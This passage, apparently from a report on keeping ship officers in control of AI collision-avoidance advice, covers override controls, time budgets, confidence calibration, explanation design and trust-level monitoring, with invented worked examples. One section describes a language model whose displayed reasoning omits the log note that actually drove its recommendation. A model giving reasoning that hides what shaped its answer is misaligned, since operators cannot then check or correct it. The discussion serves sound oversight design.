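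According to the directive, it may be impossible to explain an individual decision of a machine-learning system in human terms, so what matters is how well the system performs in testing. Test performance is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy the system, but a poor one for deciding whether to follow the recommendation on the screen. The officer can manage without a full explanation of the network's reasoning if she can compare a few of its intermediate results with what she sees. These invented requirements show what "understandable" could mean on her bridge.

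| What the officer must be able to tell | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What the system perceived | Within 10 seconds, she can point to every contact behind the recommendation and name the sensors that detected it |
| What it concluded | She can state what the system takes each contact to be, which vessel should give way, and how close they will pass |
| What would change its answer | She can name the fact on which the advice most depends, such as another vessel holding its course |
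| Whether it is outside its operating conditions | A warning appears within 5 seconds of any measured limit being crossed, and names the limit |

If the Royal Navy's autonomous vessel in the Solent had met the second requirement, the people aboard could have seen at once that it had mistaken a helicopter for a ship. The display can present this information in many ways, some of them misleading, so the requirements state what the officer must be able to tell and leave screen design for later.

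Dorton and Stanley suggest that operators should also be able to see the raw data. A person who used an AI at work told them that a new version no longer displayed it, though users had been able to see faint signals there that the AI had missed. Based on this complaint, Dorton and Stanley wrote questions for developers about what raw data users might rely on to check an output, and how to make it available when needed but hidden when not. On the bridge, a key could bring back the unprocessed radar picture.

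They built the rest of their list in the same way, from eight interviews, 29 cases in earlier publications and 30 entries in a public database of AI incidents. These yielded 101 items, which they merged into 53. The questions are easier to act on than a principle because each comes from something that happened to a user. However, the cases are about people gaining or losing trust, whether or not the system deserved it. Answering every question might therefore make the officer trust the system more without helping the officer spot a wrong recommendation.

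### What the operator must be able to do

"Governable" also needs a requirement for each ability in its definition, plus one for falling back safely. If the shipping company were considering a version of the system that can steer, the requirements, again invented, might be as follows.

| Ability | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Notice | A sound and a display tell the officer before the system moves the rudder, and she can always see whether she or the system is steering |
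| Restrict | She can limit the system to giving advice with one control, without switching off its alarms |
| Override | From her normal position, she can cancel a turn with one action, and the rudder responds within 3 seconds |
| Switch off | The control works even if the system's computer or network has failed |
| Fall back safely | The ship returns to hand steering, an alarm sounds, and the radar and charts keep working without the AI |

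An engineer can build each of these abilities and an inspector can test it, but it is harder to find the circumstances in which an operator loses one. In the European Defence Agency's case, the drone operator can choose a target, confirm it and switch the autonomous mode on or off. When the link drops several hundred metres from the target, she can no longer abort the attack or tell from her own equipment whether the drone is continuing. The agency concludes that people must settle the rules of engagement and the order of recovery actions before the flight. It adds that operators need to know which level of autonomy is active and when they can take back control.

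Switching the system off is not always safe either. Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For many machines on a factory floor, that could mean standing still, but a ship that loses its steering halfway through a turn may swing into the next lane of traffic. The company has to decide which state is safe in each kind of water and make sure that the officer can take over from there.

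### The time budget

Each of these abilities helps only if operators have enough time to use it. Mussi and colleagues describe how power grid operators calculate a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line is overloaded, for example, operators must act early enough to cool it before it expands so far that it disconnects automatically.

The same calculation works at sea. Suppose two ships are approaching each other at a closing speed of 20 knots, and the system detects the other vessel at a range of one nautical mile. They will meet in 180 seconds. The system takes 10 seconds to produce its advice, and the turn takes 90 seconds to carry the ship clear. That leaves the officer 80 seconds to read the advice, check it and decide. In general, with *R* for the detection range in nautical miles, *V* for the closing speed in knots, and *A*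 and *M* for the seconds taken by the advice and the manoeuvre,

operator's time = 3600*R*/*V* − *A* − *M*

| Detection range (nautical miles) | Closing speed (knots) | Seconds until they meet | Seconds left for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 135 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 90 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 180 | 80 |

If fog halves the detection range, the time available drops from 80 seconds to 40, which is 10 seconds less than needed. The officer still has an override button and the legal right to use it, but not enough time to do so. Halving the closing speed restores the full 80 seconds.

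Even if the formula gives a positive time, officers may not have long enough to check the advice. Suppose simulator trials show that they need 60 seconds to find the contact on the radar, look out of the window and decide. At a range of 0.75 miles they have only 35 seconds, so most would have to follow the advice unchecked or ignore it. Rearranging the formula shows when a check is possible. At a closing speed of 20 knots, the system must detect other vessels at about 0.9 miles or more. If fog limits detection to half a mile, the closing speed must not exceed about 11 knots.

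Letting the system turn the ship without waiting for the officer would not help in the fog, because the advice and the turn together take 100 seconds and the ships will meet in 90. It would help only when the detection range is between about 0.56 miles, where the system alone has just enough time to turn the ship, and 0.9 miles, where the officer has time to check the advice first.

Slowing down also has limits. If the ships are meeting head-on at 10 knots each, the officer can halve the closing speed only by stopping. Many ships also respond less readily to the rudder at low speed. If the turn took 120 seconds instead of 90, she would have 50 seconds left, not 80. A ship also takes time to lose speed, so she has to slow down when the fog arrives rather than wait for a contact to appear. The international collision regulations already require a speed suited to the visibility. The company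 can use the budget to express that duty as a number for this system and write it into its operating conditions.

### Who may change the settings

A system that met a requirement when purchased can stop meeting it if someone later changes a setting. The *Royal Majesty*'s depth alarm was useless on the night of the grounding because it was set to 0 metres. Yi recommends recording who defined an AI system's priorities, who approved them and who can change them, and making sure the responsible person has the information, skill, time and technical means to influence the outcome.

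A sensible rule for the bridge is to make the system's authority easier to reduce than to increase. The officer on watch may restrict the system or switch it off at any time, without asking anyone. Only the master may restore its authority or make an alarm less sensitive, and the system records each change for the next watch. The crew cannot change the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. The company can widen them only after new tests, and the master needs the power to refuse a voyage that would take the ship outside them.

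JSP 936 has similar rules for larger changes. If the context of use changes, the project must re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Software updates need the same care because they can change behaviour that operators have learned to expect. Suppose a new version detects large ships sooner but takes 40 seconds to produce its advice instead of 10. At a range of one mile and a closing speed of 20 knots, the officer would have 50 seconds instead of 80, and she needs 60. The company should not install the update without changing the speed limit or the authority level, even if the maker reasonably considers it an improvement.

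## Presenting outputs so that operators can check them

The officer may have to identify every contact behind a recommendation within 10 seconds, but that requirement doesn't specify what the screen should show. Designers can add a confidence figure, a statement of the system's known limits, an explanation, or several options with the evidence for each. They can also leave out the recommendation and show her only the situation. Any of these can help her find a wrong output, but most can also make one more convincing.

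### A recommendation laid out as a shipping report

Royal Navy officers already give advice in a form that another person can check. Frazer-Nash Consultancy gives an example of the "shipping report" that an officer of the watch makes to the captain. The table shows a paraphrase of this example beside an invented AI recommendation in the same form. A cable is a tenth of a nautical mile, or about 185 metres.

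| Stage | Officer's report to the captain | AI recommendation to the officer | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Vessel engaged in fishing, 40 degrees to port, at one mile | Contact 12, 25 degrees to port, at one mile; on radar but not on camera; transmits no position | Look along the bearing; bring up the raw radar picture |
| Orientation | We are 30 degrees off its port bow; its bearing is moving left; it will pass two cables to port | Probably a fishing vessel, judging by its speed; crossing from the left; will pass one cable to port | Look for a fishing vessel's lights; watch whether the bearing changes |
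| Decision | Rule 18 applies, and we give way | Rule 18 applies, and we give way | Ask whether the rule fits what she has seen |
| Action | Turn 10 degrees to starboard to pass at five cables; it is safe to do so | Turn 20 degrees to starboard to pass at four cables; no contacts on that side | Look to starboard for boats that the radar may have missed |

The Navy officer lists "vessel engaged in fishing" as an observation, presumably because he has seen it. The AI has only a radar echo, so its identification is an interpretation and belongs on the second line. The identification affects which ship must give way. Under Rule 18 of the international collision regulations, a ship under power gives way to a vessel that is fishing. If contact 12 were an ordinary motor vessel crossing from the left, and the two ships could see each other, it would have to give way and the officer would normally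 hold her course. At night, she can often tell which it is by looking for the lights that fishing vessels must show.

How far a captain accepts a report also depends on the person making it. Frazer-Nash Consultancy mentions tone of voice, lack of sleep and earlier mistakes among the factors. An AI recommendation looks the same on the screen whether the radar picture behind it is good or poor, unless the designers show the difference. A common saying on Navy bridges is "don't trust the radar – look out of the window". Each line of the AI's report should likewise give the officer something to compare with another source, such as a bearing to look along.

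The layout works only if all four lines come from the values the system used to choose the turn. If separate software writes the second line afterwards to fit the turn, the officer will read a coherent account of the situation that the system did not use in making its choice.

### When a confidence figure deserves belief

A confidence figure is the system's estimate of the chance that its output is right. Operators can believe these figures if about 90% of outputs marked 90% turn out to be right, and the same holds at every other level. Engineers call such figures calibrated, the same word researchers use for an operator's trust. In this invented test of 1,000 recommendations, the figures are too high.

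| Confidence shown | Recommendations | Sound | Share that were sound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 304 | 76% | 14 points |
| 80% | 300 | 207 | 69% | 11 points |
| 70% | 200 | 128 | 64% | 6 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

An officer who believed the figures would expect 40 unsound recommendations among the 400 marked 90%, but there are 96. The gap is widest at the top of the scale, where she is least likely to check. Engineers often summarise such a table as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of outputs at each level:

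ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of outputs at level *k*, *N* is the total number of outputs, *c*ₖ is the confidence shown at level *k*, and *a*ₖ is the share of outputs at that level that were right. For this system the error is 0.4 × 14 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0, or 10.1 points.

Figures with a small calibration error can still fail to show the officer which recommendations to check. If the system marked every recommendation 70%, it would have almost no calibration error, because 699 of the 1,000 were sound, but every recommendation would look equally reliable. The figures in the table are too high, but they rise with the share that was sound, so the maker could correct them by relabelling 90% as 76%, and so on down the scale.

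The correction would hold only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose another system marks 1,000 recommendations as 90% likely to be sound, and 900 of them are. In clear weather, 760 of the 800 recommendations (95%) are sound, but in heavy rain only 140 of the 200 (70%) are. The 90% figure is calibrated on average but 20 points too high in heavy rain. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate table for each kind of water and weather, with enough cases in each. With only 50 outputs marked 90%, chance alone could easily move the measured share of sound ones to anywhere between about 82% and 98%. It takes about 860 such outputs to measure the share to within two points.

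The officer also needs to know what the figure refers to. Suppose the system is 95% sure that an echo is a vessel, 90% sure that the vessel is fishing and 90% sure of its course. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. A screen that showed only the 95% figure would make the recommendation look much safer than it is. With a figure on each line of the shipping report, she could see which judgement was least certain.

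*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, likewise calls for several measures of confidence in systems with many parts. It describes categories for what is wrong with a piece of information, such as incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise. If the display reads "radar incomplete in rain" instead of "77%", the officer doesn't have to guess where the problem is and has a reason to look out of the window.

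Some confidence scores do not account for inputs unlike the system's training data. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the situation itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. An image classifier should report aleatoric uncertainty when a familiar sort of picture lacks the features that separate two vehicles, and epistemic uncertainty when the vehicle is of a type that was not in its training data. The skin-lesion system that Ventura and colleagues tested displayed a melanoma score, for how likely a lesion was to be melanoma, and a reliability score, for how closely the image resembled the training data. In one of the cases they chose because the scores conflicted, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the reliability score was 11, so someone who saw only the melanoma score would have had no warning that the image was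 unlike the training data.

Even an accurate figure may mislead people who find probabilities hard to interpret. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* notes a 2007 recommendation to use frequencies instead, such as "76 of 100 recommendations like this were sound". It is less clear that people decide better with frequencies, but they have the practical advantage that the officer can ask what counts as "like this".

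### How people use confidence figures

The best evidence from trained operators comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. All of them knew how reliable the system was overall, and half also saw its confidence, which the display updated as they flew.

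The pilots who were shown updated confidence figures had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. An officer who has made a turn must also be ready to reverse it, because a contact she has misjudged may still be closing. The experiment did not test overconfident figures, which might have led pilots to persist with the wrong response.

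Seeing an AI's confidence can also help operators judge when to rely on it without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict individuals' incomes with advice from an AI. When they saw its confidence, they followed it more often where the confidence was high and less often where it was low, but their final predictions were no more accurate. This is probably because doubting the AI improves a prediction only if the person knows something the AI does not. The officer often does, because she can look out of the window. If rain hides the contact from both her and the camera, low confidence gives her a reason to slow down but doesn't help her decide which way to turn.

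### Uncertainty in language models' answers

The maker might use a language model, an AI system that generates text, to write the recommendation or answer the officer's questions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested whether three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, could report uncertainty about which object an instruction referred to while solving a puzzle with a partner. When the researchers made the instructions vaguer, the models' error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Their reported uncertainty also rose, from 1.29 to 2.77 nats (a unit of entropy), which is equivalent to going from an even choice among about four possibilities to one among about 16.

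When the puzzle contained several objects that were easy to confuse, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the uncertainty they reported barely changed. If the same happened at sea, a model might report uncertainty about a vague question from the officer but none about which of five similar fishing boats she meant. The puzzle is very different from work on a ship's bridge, and later models may do better, so a maker would have to test its own system among boats that look alike.

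In a further experiment with 210 people, the same researchers varied the messages an AI sent its human partner. With only standard messages and little view of what the AI could see, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance. When the messages described the AI's move in detail and stated its uncertainty, people accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of correct ones. People also deferred to hedges in the wrong places, without making better decisions. An officer would similarly gain nothing from a warning that every recommendation "may be inaccurate".

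The way a display shows uncertainty can change how much people check the AI's output. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on advice from a language model, compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations stated in the answer, and on the answer as a whole. Token markings made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors. Relation markings made people less likely to click links or search the web, even though they did not agree with the AI more often. They seem to have treated the AI's stated uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

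Benk and Sokol cite *More is not better*, a 2026 paper by Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues on visual uncertainty cues in advice from language models. A radar screen with a shaded uncertainty zone around each of 30 contacts could have the same drawback as the token markings. The officer would see that the system had assessed its uncertainty for every contact, and might look less at the sea. A simpler display could mark only the contacts whose identity or course would change the recommendation.

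### Telling operators what the system does badly

A supplier can describe the system's weaknesses in a manual or a training session before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with their 418 participants, who were members of the British public. Everybody learned how to read the skin-lesion display. One group then saw no example outputs, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal.

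It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. Disclosing the weakness changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but the effect was small and inconsistent. The set of 15 cases that people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust in individual predictions was from the system's actual performance. The information they received beforehand explained only about 3% more. People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, although nobody told them during the task which predictions were right.

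These were members of the public judging still images, and a ship's officer who faces the consequences might take a warning more seriously. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a page of limitations in the manual. In McGuirl and Sarter's study, pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability also did worse than those who saw its confidence change during the flight. An officer who read in May that rain affects the detection of small boats still has to remember this in October, notice that the rain is heavy enough to matter and work out which contacts it affects. A message on the screen could give her this information when she needs it. An invented example is "Heavy rain: in trials, this system missed 4 in 10 small boats beyond half a mile."

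The message covers only limits that the makers have found and the sensors can measure. An officer who gets used to such warnings may take their absence to mean that all is well.

### How an explanation can make wrong advice persuasive

An explanation should help operators reject wrong outputs, but it can also make them more likely to accept all outputs, including the wrong ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy mention an earlier study in which this happened. In their own experiment, an explanation neither calibrated people's trust nor made their predictions more accurate. Only nine people took part, so this is weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

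Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are sound. Without explanations, an officer follows 70% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. Explanations raise both percentages by 15 points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations followed | 56 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Unsound recommendations followed | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 66 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

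With the explanations, the officer makes more right decisions overall, but she also follows 13 unsound recommendations instead of 10. The ship may be less safe if those unsound recommendations are turns towards boats that the system has missed, while rejecting a sound one usually causes only a short delay. The explanations helped her accept good advice, which is worthwhile if she under-trusts the system, but they did not help her tell good advice from bad.

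A fluent explanation can persuade an operator because she checks whether it makes sense and forgets to check whether it is true. "Turn to starboard because contact 12 is fishing and we must give way" makes sense even if contact 12 is a patch of rain. Reading it also takes time she could have spent looking for the boat. An explanation is more useful if it directs her to evidence she can check for herself, for example by giving the bearing on which to look.

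Explanations are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. Tomsett and colleagues imagine that an enemy paints its vehicles in a pattern absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier still produces a label, and the explanation software still highlights part of the image, but the highlighting may mean nothing. They recommend also showing epistemic uncertainty, so that the analyst knows to disregard the label and the highlighting. They also warn that many post hoc methods for explaining a neural network's outputs are hard to validate, and that some have failed basic checks.

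The same caution applies to the reasoning that a language model displays with its answer. The model generates both by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and its training rewards text that resembles good reasoning or leads to good answers. Text can do either without accurately describing the calculations inside the network, which can be affected by details that the text leaves out.

Suppose the ship's log, which the model can read, contains a note that the previous watch turned to starboard at this spot. The model recommends a turn to starboard and cites Rule 18. The officer finds that the rule fits, but the recommendation may have depended on the note. The model's maker can test for this by deleting the note and running the case again. If the recommendation changes and the original reasoning didn't mention the note, the reasoning left out part of what produced the answer. The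 officer cannot run this test in two minutes. She should treat the model's reasoning as a list of claims to check against the radar and what she sees through the window, since even reasoning that does not reflect the model's calculations may point her to a real boat.

The value of an explanation also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no form of support that was consistently best. People did best with probabilities on shape puzzles and with written explanations on verbal logic problems, though the advantage of probabilities was only a tendency. Written explanations may have helped on the logic problems because readers could check each step against the problem. Collision avoidance is mostly about positions and movement, so marks on the radar picture may be easier to check than a paragraph of text.

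### Alternatives with the evidence for each

A single recommendation encourages the officer to simply accept or reject it. If the screen shows several options and the facts each depends on, she can see which fact to check first. Here is an invented example for contact 12.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 20 degrees to starboard | Passes contact 12 at four cables | Radar detects small boats poorly in this rain | No boat is hidden on the starboard side |
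| Slow down | Leaves more time to identify the contact | The ship takes minutes to lose speed; a faster ship is following | The ship astern is keeping a lookout |
| Hold course | Correct if contact 12 is a motor vessel that should give way | It will pass at only one cable | The other vessel will act in time |

The US Navy built a similar display after its warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe earlier tests in which experienced officers sometimes kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned afterwards. Part of the new display therefore listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft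 carried a weapon to treat it as a threat, and could send a friendly aircraft to check whether it did.

A Patriot crew with such a list might have seen that calling the Tornado a missile meant assuming that a friendly aircraft would have replied. They could not have tested that assumption in a minute, but the list would have shown them that the missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Eight expert Navy teams tried a prototype of the whole display in simulated peacekeeping missions. Each team played two scenarios with it and two without. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but about the same number by the end. They also took more of the defensive actions that their rules required. The researchers lacked the resources to test each part separately, so the list of evidence may have contributed little to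 these results. Officers rated the list a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, but they spent more time looking at the graphical parts, which showed an aircraft's height, range and movement at a glance.

Lists like these can also mislead. If four items in the "for" column all come from the same radar, they may share one error, as the plotted positions on the *Royal Majesty* did, and so give weaker support than they appear to. The list may omit the best option. The order of the options influences the operator's choice, especially if the screen labels the first one "recommended" and colours it green.

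### Showing the situation instead of recommending an action

A system can report what is happening and leave the choice of action to the operator, or it can tell the operator what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier simulator study of aircraft icing, compared the two designs. Nine pilots had a status display, which reported the aircraft's condition, nine had a command display, which told them how to respond, and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches.

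Accurate information from either a status display or a command display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots who had no display, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who reads "ice on the wing" can compare the report with how the aircraft is behaving and still has to think of a response, whereas a pilot instructed to lower the nose may do so before asking why. The study recommends status displays for dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only nine pilots.

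Pilots may prefer this kind of support. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of a system for choosing where to land when a passenger has a heart attack. In the first, a table listed nearby airports with facts such as flight time, weather and distance to a hospital, and the AI marked facts that needed attention. In the second, the pilot set criteria and the AI ranked the airports, using colours to show its certainty that each airport met the criteria. The pilots seemed to prefer the first.

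The pilots also did not want to work out, during an emergency, how far to trust the system. One said he would not use it at all if he had to worry about missing information or miscalculations, because "it occupies me more than taking the decision myself." The researchers then asked what the pilots would do if the best-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone that the AI did not know about. Another pilot answered that a system with so much influence on their decisions must be able to recognise such things.

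The pilots did not want to follow the system blindly, and the two airline pilots said that they always check. They wanted to check the information, and none of them was interested in how the algorithm worked. One suggested links from each of the AI's statements to the original data, preferably in the briefing documents that pilots already use. One worried that the green colouring would encourage over-trust, while another said that seeing a lot of green would give him a good feeling.

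Three pilots viewing mock-ups over a video link are too few to settle how to design a cockpit, but they did identify a difficulty with case-by-case trust. Judging the AI can take more effort than making the decision. One solution is to do most of the work before the emergency. Pilots already keep track of airports where they could land, and one of the three said that in a real diversion his crew had carried out a plan they had made earlier. He had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years, and thought pilots would hesitate to rely on a system they saw only during diversions. A ship's display could likewise show throughout the watch which way the ship has room to turn, so that the officer has compared it with the view from the window many times before contact 12 appears.

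With this approach, the officer still has to choose the manoeuvre, which is hard if several ships close in at once. She may also come to look only at what the system highlights. And if the system misidentifies a contact, she can choose the wrong turn even though it recommended no manoeuvre.

When there is time, the system can ask an operator for her own judgement before it shows a recommendation. Marusich and colleagues call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions and cite evidence that they improve decisions, especially for people who enjoy thinking hard. They also describe a separate study in which people who searched a display themselves before seeing a computer's markings missed fewer targets. An officer could give her own shipping report first and then compare it line by line with the AI's, but hiding a warning from her would be unwise when she has only 80 seconds to act.

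The layout also affects how early the system has to detect the other vessel. Suppose the vessels are closing at 20 knots, and the response takes 10 seconds for the advice, 60 for the operator to check it and 90 for the turn. The system then has to detect the other vessel at about 0.9 nautical miles. If a marker showing where to look cut the check to 40 seconds, detection at about 0.78 miles would be enough. If the display instead added a paragraph of explanation that took 20 seconds to read and saved no time elsewhere, the distance would rise to 1 mile.

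## Computing a trust parameter from live evidence

The officer may have a confidence figure, a rain warning and several options on her screen, and still have to work out how far to trust the system. Software can do part of this work by computing a trust parameter, a running estimate of how trustworthy the system currently is. Choosing the evidence for this estimate is difficult because most of what a ship already measures concerns its machinery, and the AI can misinterpret the ship's surroundings even when the machinery supplying its data is working perfectly.

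### Searle's levels for ships

Searle, in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Manned and Unmanned Ships* (2019), proposes a scheme that reduces a ship's many measurements to one level from 0 to 4. He works for Frazer-Nash Consultancy and had in mind ships with small crews, where one person might have to watch hundreds of signals. He divides trustworthiness into five aspects, adapted from a British specification for software:

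- safety: operating without an unacceptable risk of harm
- reliability: working as requested without developing a fault
- availability: performing a task when asked
- resilience: continuing to work after a fault or damage
- security: working without accidental or malicious outside interference

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Complete trust | The system should behave as specified |
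| 3 | High trust | It should behave as specified, but some parts or aspects are below their best |
| 2 | Medium trust | It can do a limited set of tasks, with more oversight |
| 1 | Low trust | There is a high risk that it cannot perform suitably |
| 0 | No trust | Nobody can guarantee its behaviour |

The calculation starts before the voyage, when experts score the design, operating history and maintenance of each piece of equipment, such as a radar or a gearbox, on all five aspects. The lowest score caps that equipment's level. In Searle's example, a mission-planning system scores 4 on everything except maintenance, where inspectors' findings lower its reliability and availability scores to 3. Its level therefore cannot exceed 3 on that voyage, however well it runs.

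At sea, software monitors three kinds of signal. Performance signals, such as a generator's voltage, compare what the equipment delivers with what the crew asked of it. Capability signals, such as the number of working generators, show what is in reserve. Health signals, such as vibration in a turbine, give early signs of trouble. When a signal behaves abnormally, the software assigns the anomaly to one of five types and looks up a score for each of five aspects in a table that experts filled in beforehand. The equipment's level is the average of the five scores, rounded down.

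This is Searle's example table for the performance of a propulsion motor, with a last column added for comparison.

| Anomaly | Safety | Reliability | Availability | Resilience | Security | Mean | Level | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss of the signal | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard limit exceeded | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Soft limit exceeded | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
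| Increased variance | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Value drift | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |

A hard limit marks a state that significantly affects the motor's function, while a soft limit gives earlier warning. Increased variance means the signal is noisier, and value drift means its usual value is changing. "Total loss" means the monitoring signal is lost. The motor may still be running perfectly, but the level falls because nobody can tell without the signal.

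Each function, such as propulsion or sensing, then takes the lowest level among its equipment, and the ship takes the lowest level among its functions. An engineer can monitor the level for the gearbox, while the captain can check the level for propulsion as a whole before a difficult manoeuvre.

### What averages, caps and minimums do

When the motor exceeds a hard limit, its reliability score is 1, which on its own would mean low trust. But its security score is 4, and the average score of 2.6 rounds down to level 2. Taking the lowest score instead would give level 1. The two methods give different levels in three of the five rows. Searle suggests that some aspects might deserve more weight in particular conditions, but counting reliability twice would only lower the average to 2.3, which is still level 2.

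Averaging can hide much worse problems. A motor that scored 0 for safety and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and receive level 3, "high trust". A motor with four 4s and a single 3 would also receive level 3, though it may have little wrong with it. Averaging lets a high security score offset a low safety score, which few captains would accept.

Using the lowest score as the level also has a drawback. A drifting signal that raises a minor security concern would lower the motor's level to 2 even if the motor could still propel the ship. Officers who often see low levels without consequences may start to ignore them. A compromise would be to average the scores but cap the level at the lower of the safety and reliability scores.

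With a cap, the equipment's level becomes

level = min(cap, ⌊(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄ + *a*₅) / 5⌋)

where *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the five scores and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A cap of 3 changes nothing when the motor exceeds a hard limit, since its level is already 2. Searle also mentions using the earlier assessment as a scaling factor. If a cap of 3 out of 4 multiplied the average by 0.75, the same motor would score 1.95 and fall to level 1. The cap treats old maintenance problems as a limit on the best case, whereas scaling assumes that they make every new fault worse.

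Here is an invented ship with one fault and one cap.

| Function | Equipment | Live level | Cap | Equipment's level | Function's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | Motor (hard limit exceeded) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | Gearbox | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Sensing | Radar (overdue for maintenance) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Camera | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Communications | Radio | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ship is at level 2. Averaging the three functions would have given 3 and hidden the motor's problem. But the minimum rule ignores spares, so the level would still be 2 if the ship had a second, independent motor that could do the whole job.

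The minimum also becomes more sensitive to false alarms as the number of pieces of equipment grows. Suppose a ship has 40 pieces, and at any moment each has a 1% chance of showing an anomaly when nothing is wrong. If these false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, so a ship with nothing wrong would spend about a third of its time below level 4.

Searle allows operators to override anomalies in equipment they don't need for the present task, which removes some of these nuisances. An officer who over-trusts the system could use this control to dismiss a real warning, so the display should show what she has excluded. Makers can also weight components by the harm their failure would cause. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) combines failure predictions for a ship's components into a risk state for the whole ship, and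 notes that a fault in the main engine may carry far more risk than one in a pump.

Whatever the rule, these levels are not tied to error rates. Level 3 does not mean that 90% of outputs, or any other share, are sound, so nobody can yet say whether it is accurate. A shipping company could measure the share of sound recommendations at each level by recording the level with each recommendation and checking later which ones were sound. If 92% were sound at level 4 and 91% at level 3, the difference between the levels would not help the officer decide when to check.

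Searle calls the scheme a concept and reports no trial of it, and none appears to have been published since. In later work involving the same consultancy, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and arrived at eight categories, including usability and ethics. Their framework does not cite Searle and mostly concerns assessment before a system enters service, with monitoring afterwards where needed. In a hypothetical example, they plot each quality against its own minimum rather than averaging them, so a failure in one stays visible.

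### A healthy ship can misread the scene

The Royal Navy's autonomous vessel in the Solent stopped for a helicopter because its software mistook it for a ship. The engines, the AIS receiver and the computers may all have been working properly. If so, a scheme that monitored only equipment could have put the vessel at level 4 during the error.

Searle's list of functions includes sensing, which covers interpretation of the surroundings, but the example he gives for a sensor is its signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio shows how clearly the sensor is receiving, not whether software has interpreted the input correctly. A strong, clean transmission from a helicopter would score well even if the software misinterpreted it.

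Other methods of checking equipment during operation can have the same gap. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an underwater vehicle whose developers re-evaluate part of this argument with live data, to detect random hardware faults and judge whether the sensors are reliable. This is better than never updating the argument, but the AI can still misinterpret data from a sensor that has no hardware fault. The trust parameter therefore also needs evidence about the AI's interpretation to estimate whether operators should rely on its recommendation.

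### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection software compares each new input with the AI's training data. For example, a neural network turns a radar picture into a list of numbers that represent its features. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar lists. The software measures how far the new list is from those of the training pictures and flags the new picture if the distance exceeds a threshold.

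*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) applies the idea to a ship's movement, using a software model of the vessel called a digital twin. The method is meant for ships at any level of autonomy, including those where the system only advises, but it needs enough data from the vessel's operation.

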